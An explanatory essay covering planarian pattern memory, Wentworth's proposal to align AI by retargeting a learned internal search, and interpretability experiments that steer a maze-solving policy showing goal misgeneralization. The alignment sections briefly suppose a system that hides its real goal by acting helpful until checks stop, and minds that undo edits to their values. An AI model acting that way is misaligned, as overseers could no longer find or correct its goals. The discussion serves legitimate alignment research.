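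The rival explanation is that the treatment switches between two states that the worm's known polarity signals can already produce. In planarians, cells release signals called Wnt proteins that distinguish tail from head. The gene *wnt1* is active at the tail end, and a gene for a Wnt inhibitor at the head end. Silencing *wnt1*, or the gene for β-catenin, which passes on the Wnt signal inside cells, produces heads in place of tails. Silencing Wnt inhibitors produces worms with two tails. If each wound can become either a head or a tail, a trunk with two wounds has four possible outcomes, including two heads, which an experimenter can get without writing a description of a two-headed worm anywhere.

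Two-headed worms sometimes appear without treatment, which also suggests that the worm's ordinary machinery can produce this state. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, a critique of a different experiment by Levin's group, mentions four of them in a single untreated culture of another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*. In reply, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* objects that evidence from other species reveals little about *D. japonica*. The group had observed many thousands of *D. japonica* over 17 years and found spontaneous two-headed worms to be extremely rare.

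However, Wnt signals alone don't easily explain all the results. Earlier work by the same laboratory found that SCH-28080 suppresses extra heads even in worms with silenced β-catenin. In another experiment, Durant and colleagues waited until a tail gene was active at the rear wound and then applied octanol from day 2 to day 5. By day 5, the gene's activity had disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in three others. The researchers also argue that current models of Wnt signalling don't explain the persistence of the two-headed form, the role of chance or the reversal.

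The researchers infer that voltage acts before the genes that build a head, and the evidence for that is fairly good. But it doesn't show that voltage alone stores the outcome. A feedback loop in which voltage and Wnt signals maintain each other could also persist for months and respond to a change in either one. The altered worms had normal tail-gene activity, which counts against a hidden difference in Wnt signalling, but the tests covered only a few genes, and the researchers acknowledge that others might differ.

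The question of whether voltage or Wnt carries the memory is easily confused with the question of whether the memory can hold many targets or only select among a few. The two sides may be closer on the second question than they seem, since Durant and colleagues themselves describe the voltage gradient as a "bistable pattern memory switch".

A researcher could settle the second question by trying to store a body that the worm does not already have a way of producing. Suppose the researcher depolarised a patch on the worm's left side, one-third of the way from the head, and a third head grew there. The researcher would then stop the treatment, cut off the new head and the tissue around it, and see whether it grew back in the same place. The voltage pattern would behave like a register if this worked wherever the patch was placed, and like a switch if the worm always ended up with one of a few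 bodies. Varying the dose would also help distinguish the two. With a switch, a stronger dose makes more worms flip but doesn't change what they become, whereas a graded target should produce a graded range of bodies.

Deer antlers come closer to passing such a test. Levin describes how a deer sheds a wounded branched antler but, in later years, grows an extra branch where the wound was. The location of a wound can vary, so the animal seems to store more information than a choice between two states.

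Planarians have so far produced only a few alternative bodies. Besides worms with two heads, two tails or no head, *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* describes two other kinds. Oviedo and colleagues obtained cross-shaped worms with four heads, and other researchers silenced β-catenin and got worms with heads all around the edge. The latter had a disorganised pharynx, the tube through which planarians feed, or none at all. Most of the alternative bodies differ from the normal one only in which edges become heads and which become tails.

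García-Morales (2017), in *Continuum percolation theory of epimorphic regeneration*, shows that even extra heads do not require a new stored target. The model contains an explicit map of voltages that determines what each part of the growing tissue becomes. Weakening the connections between cells blurs the information about position in this map, which makes the body more symmetrical and produces four-headed worms.

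The shape of the head varies more. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues treated decapitated *G. dorotocephala* worms with octanol. Some regrew heads and brains shaped like those of three other species. But chance determined which shape appeared, and all three already exist in nature. No one can yet calculate what head a given change to the tissue will produce. *Collective intelligence*, a 2024 review, gives the example of replacing half of a worm's stem cells with those of a species that has a different head. No existing model predicts whether the next head the worm grew would match one species, fall between the two or keep changing.

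## Redirecting a learned search

The codes in growing tissue worked for little beyond the targets the tissue had learned to grow. A system that searches by comparing possible plans against a goal might do better, because it may be able to work out how to reach a goal it has never pursued, as a route planner does with an unfamiliar address.

John Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", would use this property to control AI systems. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* starts from a common habit among alignment researchers, which someone else had pointed out to Wentworth. Researchers would describe an elaborate training scheme and then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, which reveal what a network's internal numbers represent. Wentworth argues that anyone who had such tools could skip the scheme. The argument has four premises:

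1. Training produces a general search process inside the network.
2. That process takes its goal as an input.
3. The network has an internal concept for what its developers want.
4. Interpretability tools can find both the goal input and the concept.

If all four hold, the developers can write the concept into the goal input, and the network will apply its planning skill to the new goal.

The target concept might be human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. Wentworth guesses that a network's internal language can express "user intention" more easily than "human values". The developers would probably have to compose the goal in that language, since no ready-made concept is likely to fit. They would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed, to prevent a capable system with the wrong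 goal from developing.

### Why training might produce general search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The process doesn't have to solve every possible problem. Guess-and-check, in which a system generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones, becomes unworkable as problems grow because the number of possible plans grows too quickly. Some readers of the original proposal had pictured this kind of search.

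People rarely plan this way. Someone who needs groceries doesn't imagine hundreds of complete shopping trips. They can choose a store later because there are a dozen around town, but their calendar is nearly full, so they look for a free slot first. Frozen food has to go straight home, so they prefer a slot at the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans at once.

Heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, may not carry over from one goal to another. A heuristic that is good for shopping may be useless for moderating an online debate. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a new goal would leave the search without guidance. Wentworth answers this objection by arguing that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring most of its constraints. The system solves the easier version and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem.

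In a maze, the constraints to ignore are the walls. Without them, the shortest route from any junction to the destination is a straight line of length

h = √((x − X)² + (y − Y)²)

where (x, y) is the junction's position and (X, Y) is the destination's. Suppose a search has reached two junctions by paths of equal length. Junction A is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the entrance, and junction B is 6 metres east of it. If the destination is 6 metres east and 8 metres north, h is 5 metres for A and 8 for B, so the search explores from A first. If we move the destination to 9 metres east and 4 metres north, h is 6 metres for A and 5 for B, so it starts with B.

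We changed only X and Y, and both the heuristic and the search adapted. The heuristic h, the straight-line distance to the goal, can lead the search into a dead end, but the search then backs up and tries elsewhere. A standard method called A* adds h to the distance already travelled and always extends the path with the lowest total. It still finds the shortest route because walls can only make the remaining route longer than h.

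Other heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. A busy person can start with the calendar when planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema, whereas someone with plenty of free time gains little from this. Wentworth attributes this to a few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, that limit most plans in a given environment. A system that has learned to deal with them can reuse what it has learned when its goal changes.

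The best reason to expect a learned search to have a replaceable goal is that a search can call itself on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, from Sacramento to Portland and from Portland to Seattle. Each of these is a smaller problem of the same kind, so one procedure can handle them all if it accepts different endpoints. The system then needs a goal input to solve these subproblems, even if nobody outside it ever wants to change the goal.

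Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions. If a skill uses fewer of a network's parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so more possible networks have that skill and training is more likely to find one. A single search process takes fewer parameters than a separate routine for every problem, provided training includes a wide variety of problems. Thane Ruthenis adds that an agent in the real world often meets situations unlike any it has seen, where memorised responses fail.

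In a 2022 comment, Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that training does not select for internal search, disputes the point about compactness. He argues that if most of a large model's parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he says that in practice they could shrink models only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replies that even if only half the directions in which the parameters could vary made no difference, that would be a lot of freedom, and that those directions need not line up with individual parameters that could be deleted.

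Vendrov nevertheless came to think internal search was substantially more likely, because relaxation is a general method for producing heuristics. But Vendrov thinks the argument from recursion applies only to networks that can run the same computation repeatedly. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it has no such loop within a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back does have a loop, part of which runs through the text.

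These arguments show that general search would be useful and that efficient forms of it are possible. Experiments on trained agents are needed to determine whether training produces it.

### Heuristics that serve only one goal

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the AI systems that matter most will contain a search of this kind. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah says that expecting one is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. Shah also argues that training will select strongly for efficiency. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of its skill would come from whatever process proposed those plans.

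Suppose a travel program proposes ten routes, all of them to beaches, and then picks the fastest. If we change its goal to reaching a mountain village, it will pick the route to whichever beach is nearest the village. The program uses the new goal correctly, but none of the routes it can choose from goes to the village. The animal that had always walked past the spring had a similar problem when its goal changed from food to water.

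Wentworth replied that relaxation can supply new proposals and heuristics for a new goal, as in the maze. Shah then asked what sort of system Wentworth had in mind. In one design, the whole system is a search with a single permanent goal. Training would favor shortcuts that work only for that goal, since the system never has to pursue another. In a different design, search is a tool, and another part of the system decides what to search for. Editing one request to the tool would then do little, because that other part would keep making its own requests.

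Mark Xu, a commenter on the same proposal, illustrated the problem of specialised shortcuts with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searches ahead through possible moves, which could serve many goals. But it also relies on heuristics for judging which positions are likely to lead to a win, and on endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Xu imagines giving it the goal of maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can't gain more, but a goal such as finishing the game with as many pawns as possible would illustrate the same problem. Stockfish could keep the rules of chess and its search procedure, but it would need new heuristics for judging positions and new endgame tables computed from scratch.

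Xu expects the loss to be large because specialised methods often make a system many times faster. In an extreme example, a program that sorts ten names by trying random orders is choosing among 3,628,800 possibilities, whereas a good sorting method needs a few dozen comparisons. By this reasoning, a general search that lost its shortcuts might be unable to compete with systems that kept theirs.

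Wentworth largely accepts this but replies that highly specialised systems won't have general intelligence, and that most of the danger comes from systems that do. Xu answers that general intelligence doesn't make an agent equally good at everything. People seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and they build specialised tools for tasks they do badly. A general AI system would probably build such tools too, and would find it easier to build them for results it can measure than for something like human values.

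Another commenter thought that an inefficient but retargeted system might be good enough, especially if developers could also retarget all the other relevant systems. Xu thought the likely efficiency gap was too large for that, even under moderate competition. They were partly answering different questions. On Xu's argument, an edit could still change the system's goal, but the system would probably pursue the new goal less well. How much less well depends on how many of its heuristics came from the environment and how many from the old goal, which nobody can determine without examining the particular system.

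### The outermost call

Shah had another objection to the design in which search is a tool. If developers could replace the part that chooses what to search for with a fixed goal without crippling the system, why wouldn't training have done the same, with reward as the fixed goal?

Wentworth's answer was that the system needs to keep setting goals for its own sub-problems. Only the "outermost call", the request that starts the whole search, has to change. The route planner's requests might look like this:

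- Los Angeles to Seattle
  - Los Angeles to Sacramento
  - Sacramento to Portland
  - Portland to Seattle

If someone replaces Seattle with Denver in the top line before the search begins, the planner will break the journey into different stages, perhaps by way of Las Vegas, without anyone having to edit the lower lines. If someone only changes Sacramento to Fresno in the lower lines, the traveller will take a different road but still end up in Seattle. Writing Denver into every line would be worse, because the stages would no longer connect.

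If one procedure handles every level, the edit needed to redirect the search is smaller but harder to find, because goals and subgoals may look alike in the activations. An experimenter who overwrites a subgoal may see the system head somewhere new and conclude that its goal has changed. To check, the experimenter would have to let the system run long enough to see whether it returned to the old destination.

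Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this structure, and saw no strong reason why retargeting such a system would fail. But Shah expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role.

### Could someone retarget a human?

Shah expected that nobody could easily retarget an adult, even with complete access to the person's brain. Wentworth thought that retargeting was basically possible, but that the result would be very unlike a normal human.

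Wentworth's evidence was the work of a man called Benito, who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and written moderation policies for the website LessWrong. Benito did many of these tasks only once, so he can't have had a practised routine for each. Some part of him must be able to take an unfamiliar goal and produce a plan. Wentworth concedes that most people use this ability only occasionally and otherwise rely on habits and remembered solutions.

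The argument resumed in the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell. One commenter thought that, after perhaps a century of work in philosophy and neuroscience, someone might be able to make a person work on a chosen mathematical problem for ten minutes, as people already do out of passing curiosity. But after a while, the person's usual drives, habits and principles would take over again. These are spread throughout the mind, and each makes sense only in combination with the rest.

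The commenter illustrated the difficulty by imagining a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small edit at the start could make this person spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later, the person would wonder why they were working on it. Someone might try to edit out the ability to ask that question, but a mathematician needs much the same ability to decide which approaches are worth pursuing.

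The commenter also considered having the editor implant a false memory of a promised reward, but if a convincing reward would work, it would be simpler to offer a real one. Making the person fascinated by the problem might work if it were close to their existing interests. For an unfamiliar problem, the editor would first have to build a network of related interests, and working out which ones would help might be a large part of solving the problem. After several hours of thought, the commenter had become somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided the editor would accept perhaps a tenth of the person's full effort.

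Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from a thought experiment. People can ask themselves what they would do if they wanted something completely different, and the plans they come up with are not much worse than their real ones. Their ability to plan therefore seems largely independent of their goals, at least for short periods. An edit that started such a thought experiment and kept it from ending would redirect a great deal of planning ability.

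Both sides accept that people have a planner that can take on temporary goals, but they disagree about whether a person's lasting goals are stored in the planner's input. In a human, the outermost call to the planner might come from many values and habits spread across the system, so the planner could have an explicit goal even though the person's own goals were diffuse. If the islander returned to their old interests after ten minutes of mathematics, the edit would have been only a temporary disturbance, like the matrix that removed the lizard's tail only while researchers kept applying it. So the first two premises can be true of part of the system without the conclusion following for the whole system.

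### Finding a concept and pointing at it

Retargeting also requires something to write into the goal input. Wentworth hopes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that many different minds in the same environment therefore form largely the same concepts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* illustrates this with a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so detailed predictions soon fail. Only a few quantities remain useful for prediction, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is a fact about the gas, so it should apply to any observer, human or machine.

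However, a concept can be useful to every mind even if some minds lack it. Gases behaved the same way in 1600, but nobody then had a precise concept of entropy. A commenter on the 2025 update also doubts that the gas is a good model for human values. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no particular use for them.

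Even if the network has the right concept, developers still have to recognise it. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), also by Wentworth, describes this as translation between the network's concepts and human ones. Existing methods tend to assume that concepts correspond to single neurons, to directions in the activations or to simple patterns in the parameters. These units often represent several unrelated things at once. Wentworth thinks researchers choose them because they are easy to measure, when they should be finding out which units the network actually uses.

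The match doesn't have to be perfect. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V the value that the network's concept gives it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the best outcome according to V and b is the one that is truly best, then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest V. The search therefore loses at most 2ε by using the approximate concept.

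This guarantee fails if the concept is badly wrong anywhere the search can reach. In Wentworth's example, a Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it produces makes huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. When the planners judge it by weight instead, it makes big, useless lumps of metal. Number and weight are reasonable measures of an ordinary factory's output, but they fail in exactly the cases that score highest. A powerful search is especially likely to find such cases, so an error that is harmless in a weak system could be disastrous in a stronger one.

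A concept can also change after developers have pointed the search at it, which is known as the pointer resolution problem. A network learns its concepts only as precisely as its training requires, and a vague concept may later split into several sharper ones. The stored goal is then ambiguous, and the system could adopt a meaning its developers did not intend.

Suppose a young child thinks whales are fish, and someone permanently sets the child's goal to protecting fish. When the child later learns that whales are mammals, the goal could mean protecting fish in the biologist's sense or protecting everything the child used to call fish. Both are reasonable extensions of the old concept, but only the second protects whales. The original edit doesn't determine which meaning applies, and the person who made it may never have considered the difference.

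In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, describes two ways this could happen. The system may learn new things, or it may consider an inventive plan that would create situations its concepts have never had to cover. Byrnes also points out that a system early in training may not yet have the concept its developers want it to pursue.

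Wentworth acknowledges that a target might stop working when the system revises its concepts, and wants a system competent enough to handle such changes. Developers could also check and correct the target throughout training. That might keep the concept and the goal aligned, but developers would need a reliable account of what they want, and they would lose some of the convenience of making one edit to a finished system.

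### A system that hides its goal

A researcher can look for a network's concept of a dog by showing it pictures of dogs and observing which activations respond. Byrnes notes that the network's own intentions are harder to find because no picture reliably brings them out, and calls this the first-person problem.

The problem would be worse if the system were concealing its goal. A system might work out that its developers will retrain it if they discover its ultimate goal, and so adopt the subgoal of being helpful until they stop checking. In every test, researchers would find a search for ways to help. If they mistook this subgoal for the outermost call and replaced it, the hidden goal would survive and could generate new subgoals later.

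A goal hidden from behavioural tests may still be visible to interpretability tools. If the goal affects the system's plans, something in the network must carry that influence, and a good enough tool could trace it. But the tool would have to work without any clue from behaviour about where to look. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to detect search processes, describes a more basic obstacle. It argues that researchers don't have a clear idea of what "search" is, and that there are probably many more kinds than the familiar examples suggest.

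Shah prefers safety methods that can use weaker tools. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a judge and try to expose flaws in each other's cases. If one shows that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, the judge can act on that without knowing the opponent's whole goal. Retargeting can't use such partial evidence, because an editor has to know what to overwrite.

A successful edit might also not last. The commenter who proposed the island example thinks that some minds would try to undo a change to their values once they noticed it. Developers would then have to change both the goal and whatever makes the system try to restore the old one.

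### What the proposal leaves unsolved

Alignment researchers distinguish between outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is ensuring that the trained system actually has it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* offers a solution only to inner alignment. If its premises hold, developers can set the system's goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it. Wentworth concedes that they would still have to choose the goal, and that giving a superintelligent system a slightly wrong one could be fatal. He therefore doesn't consider the basic method robust enough for such a system. He would prefer a goal that fails gracefully, such as one that leaves the system willing to accept further correction.

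Wentworth also accepts that either the natural abstraction hypothesis or the assumption of retargetable search could be false. He suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway, but this depends on whether dangerous abilities require that kind of search. If a large collection of specialised heuristics can also produce them, developers could face a dangerous system with no goal input to edit.

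Some people thought that OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, had undermined Shah's argument about efficiency. Shah disagreed. Shah had expected models to get better results by thinking for longer, but considered this very different from having an explicit internal goal that someone can replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have such a goal, and was uncertain whether later superintelligence would.

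Shah agreed that a user can redirect near-future systems just by changing the prompt. If that remained true up to superintelligence, there would be no serious alignment problem. Retargeting is for systems that pursue something other than what their prompts specify. Being able to change the prompt therefore doesn't show that the system's own goal can be changed.

At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still the final step of Wentworth and Lorell's plan. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that they had spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on the mathematics of natural abstraction and were now looking for a way to begin the next stage. They had made more progress on which features of the world make good concepts than on how a network stores them. Anyone writing a complicated human concept into a goal input needs to know both, but a goal as simple as a position in a maze may require much less knowledge.

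## A maze-solving network whose target can be moved

Mini and colleagues redirected a trained maze-solving policy by finding and editing its internal representation of a goal. The goal was a position in the maze, which is about as simple as a goal can be. They believe they were the first to locate such a representation in a policy network larger than a toy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralization. Mini and colleagues chose it because it misgeneralized its goal, was too large to understand at a glance, and operated in a setting that people can easily picture.

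### Cheese or corner

The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze. At each step, it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or doing nothing. It has 15 convolutional layers, in which each number depends only on a small patch of the layer before, and the same multipliers apply to every patch. A number in the middle of the network therefore mostly reflects one part of the maze, and each channel works as a rough map. The network has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture alone.

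The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25. They have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. Training used 100,000 mazes and lasted 200 million steps. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right.

At test time the cheese can be anywhere. The informative mazes are those with a "decision square", a fork where the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separate. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a fork and cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In most of the others, it navigated successfully to the top-right corner instead.

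The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. A simple statistical model predicted it correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Removing the distance to the corner reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese runs through walls, so it would not affect a mouse that only minimized steps. But removing it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Mini and colleagues are less sure that it influences the choice.

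Goal misgeneralization is usually explained by saying that two goals fit the training equally well and the network happens to learn the wrong one. This explanation works for a sibling network that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, which learned to go to that square and ignore cheese elsewhere. It fits the five-by-five network less well, as a comment on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues points out. A mouse that went to the corner and stopped there would often have missed the cheese, so that goal would not have earned full reward in training. The network seems to have learned at least two tendencies, neither of which always prevails, and the layout of the maze determines which is stronger. In a few mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles in a dead end some way below the corner.

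### Eleven maps of the cheese

The team focused on a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers at the position of the cheese and negative numbers elsewhere. When the cheese moved in the picture, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese in dozens of mazes and had no other visible effect. The researchers looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese.

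A channel that tracks the cheese might still have no influence on the moves, like the display on the walker, which only shows the goal. Mini and colleagues checked this by resampling, or replacing some activations with those from a different input. They ran the network on a second maze with different walls and saved the activations in its eleven cheese channels. Then they ran it on the first maze with the saved activations in those eleven channels and left the other 117 alone.

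If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the places differ, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 40% is low partly because a different cheese position often calls for the same move at the fork, and partly because this mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the corner. When the copied activations came from a maze with such distant cheese, the mouse headed for the corner. The 11% is more of a problem, because it means that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. A second test, which averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, gave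 similar results.

| Channels overwritten | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the other channels, the position of the cheese in the second maze made hardly any difference, as it should. But the cheese channels' figure in the first column should have been near zero, and it is higher than the random channels' figure. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had expected a cleaner result. The team's best guess is that the channels it picked have an unusually strong influence on the moves, so any disturbance to them has a noticeable effect.

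### Moving the target by hand

The simplest edit changes one activation out of 32,768. The experimenter chooses a square in the maze, finds the matching position in channel 55, and sets that activation to +5.5 at every step. Real cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6. The researchers found the value 5.5 by trial and error on a single maze, without any training. The targeting is approximate because the channel's 16-by-16 grid covers a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares, so each activation corresponds to an area about a square and a half across.

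The mouse often walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. In another version, the researchers also set every other number in the channel to −0.2, which erased the channel's mark of the real cheese. They could still steer the mouse to the chosen area about as well as before, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the direct route from the start to a target square and multiplied the probabilities of all the moves along it. Long routes would always score badly on that product, so they took its nth root, where n is the number of steps:

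normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a route has four steps, and the mouse takes each of the first three correct moves with probability 0.9 and the last with probability 0.1. The product is about 0.073, and its fourth root is about 0.52. The measure is therefore a typical probability per step, and it can be fairly high even when the mouse nearly always misses the final turn.

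On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels by a smaller amount each (+1.0). This difference compounds over a route. If the probability at each step were a constant 0.647, the mouse would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reaching a target 20 steps away without a pause or wrong turn. At 0.695, the chance would be about 1 in 1,400. These chances are not success rates, because a mouse that hesitates or steps back can still reach the target.

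Mini and colleagues do not give a matching average for the unedited network, so these two figures alone can't show how much the edits achieved. They do compare the edited and unedited networks square by square, using a set of seven channels they judged the most effective. They sorted the targets by distance from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner. The edit raised the path probability at every distance, and by the largest factor, about 5, for targets near that route.

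The absolute path probability fell from about 0.9 for targets on the route to the corner to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. Beyond that it was roughly 0.2, which is what a mouse choosing at random among its five actions would score. So for remote targets, the edit mainly weakens the mouse's usual tendency to walk the other way. One of the researchers guessed, without running the numbers, that in the largest mazes the edit would succeed about half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom-right.

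Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. They are probably right, but some of the gap may also come from the edits themselves, which put a single large number in each channel instead of the pattern that real cheese produces. To separate the two explanations, researchers could copy the eleven channels' activations from a run with cheese on the target square and compare the effect with that of real cheese.

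Real cheese is also the benchmark for such an edit. The unedited mouse passes by real cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner, most often when the two are far apart. The edited mouse passes by false targets in much the same places, because the edit relies on the network's existing tendency to pursue cheese and shares its limits.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

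The other edits change the whole layer at once. Mini and colleagues call the first a cheese vector. With the mouse on its starting square, they ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations:

c = A(maze with cheese) − A(maze without cheese)

At every later step they replaced the current activations A with

A + αc

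where α (alpha) sets the strength and direction. On the starting square, α = −1 gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, because the first term of c cancels. Once the mouse moves, the activations change and the cancellation is no longer exact. The network had never had to cope with such a mixture in training, and the edit might easily have ruined its ability to find its way.

The mouse walked as competently as before but mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the result.

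Subtracting the vector seems to make the network act as if the cheese were not there. A vector from one maze has the same effect in another maze if the cheese there is within about two squares of its original position, and it generally fails if the cheese is somewhere else. In some mazes, the mouse makes the same choices after the subtraction as it does when the cheese is deleted from the maze, although in a few its choices differ. This would also explain why adding the vector (α = +1) does not attract the mouse more strongly to the cheese, since the network has already detected the cheese and the addition only repeats that signal.

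Turner then looked for a vector that would attract the mouse to the corner. An earlier search for further vectors had failed, but by now the team knew the network better. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the open squares of the maze extended closer to the corner of the picture. Turner altered a maze in this way and took the difference, with the mouse and the cheese in the same places both times:

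t = A(maze with a path opened to the corner) − A(original maze)

This was the first thing Turner tried, after five minutes' thought. In one maze, the mouse normally settles in a dead end short of the corner, but adding t sent it all the way there. Adding half of t had a minor effect, adding ten times t still left the mouse's behaviour mostly sensible, and adding twenty times t wrecked it. A vector from one maze often works in another, though a vector from a very small maze led the mouse to the centre of a large maze. Adding t while subtracting c made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

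However, subtracting t does not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner did not know why. Each vector comes from the difference between two pictures, so it may mainly change what the later layers detect in the maze, which would explain both failures. Subtracting c would hide the cheese, and adding t would create signs of an opening that does not exist. Adding c or subtracting t would change little, because the network has already detected the cheese and the maze has no such opening to remove. Nobody has tested this idea, and the researchers suspected instead that t raises the priority of going to the corner.

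Langosco and colleagues rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, but it sometimes goes to the corner instead. The two vector edits that worked make this fault worse, and the two that would have corrected it had almost no effect.

A July 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer with some success. Many channels there correspond to directions. The mouse goes up when the values in channel 121 have a high total, and right when those in channel 73 do. These channels reliably indicate the way to the cheese when it is in the training block. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often indicate the route to the corner, and the mouse still follows them. At forks where channel 73 was high, the path to the cheese went right in only 33% of cases, but the mouse turned right in 98%.

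The follow-up then tested 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is evidence that the channel causes some of the misdirected walks. But the edit helps because of where the cheese was placed. It removes a tendency to go up and does not explain how the network selects a destination.

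### A new goal or a false belief

A commenter on the original write-up asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. On that view, the mouse's goal is still to reach cheese, and it walks to the chosen square because the edited channel gives that square as the cheese's location. The edit would then be like the stuck thermometer that overheats a house while the dial stays the same.

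Much of the evidence fits this view. The positive patch in channel 55 follows the cheese around the maze, and subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. Another commenter suggested trying the subtraction at different layers. At the first layer, it would amount to painting out the cheese. The subtraction should keep working at later layers if they are still decoding the picture, and the layer where it stops working would mark where planning has begun. By this reasoning, its success halfway through the network suggests that the picture is still being decoded there.

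The researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a target that normally coincides with the cheese, so changing where the network places the cheese counts as changing the motivation. They also said that any motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually, so it's no surprise that one of them looks like a record of a position.

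The general point is sound, but the definition is too broad. By this definition, an experimenter who painted a fake piece of cheese into the picture could also claim to have retargeted the network, since the later layers would respond in much the same way.

The second reply cited evidence that different channels tracking the cheese seem to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze. It is hard to see why the channels would differ if all eleven were copies of one neutral record, which suggests that they are already tied to particular ways of pursuing cheese. This evidence is not decisive, because a system can use several detectors of the same object for different purposes without any of them holding a desire.

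The commenter CatGoddess accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts and that editing the mouse's belief does redirect it, but did not expect the method to work on more capable agents. CatGoddess argued that if an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs about the world would not reliably produce a general kind of behaviour, such as petting every cat in the area. To make a cheese-seeker do that, an editor might have to convince it that cats are cheese, and the false belief would affect everything else it did with cats and cheese. CatGoddess thought some other part of an agent, such as an explicit measure of how good each outcome is, might allow this wider control.

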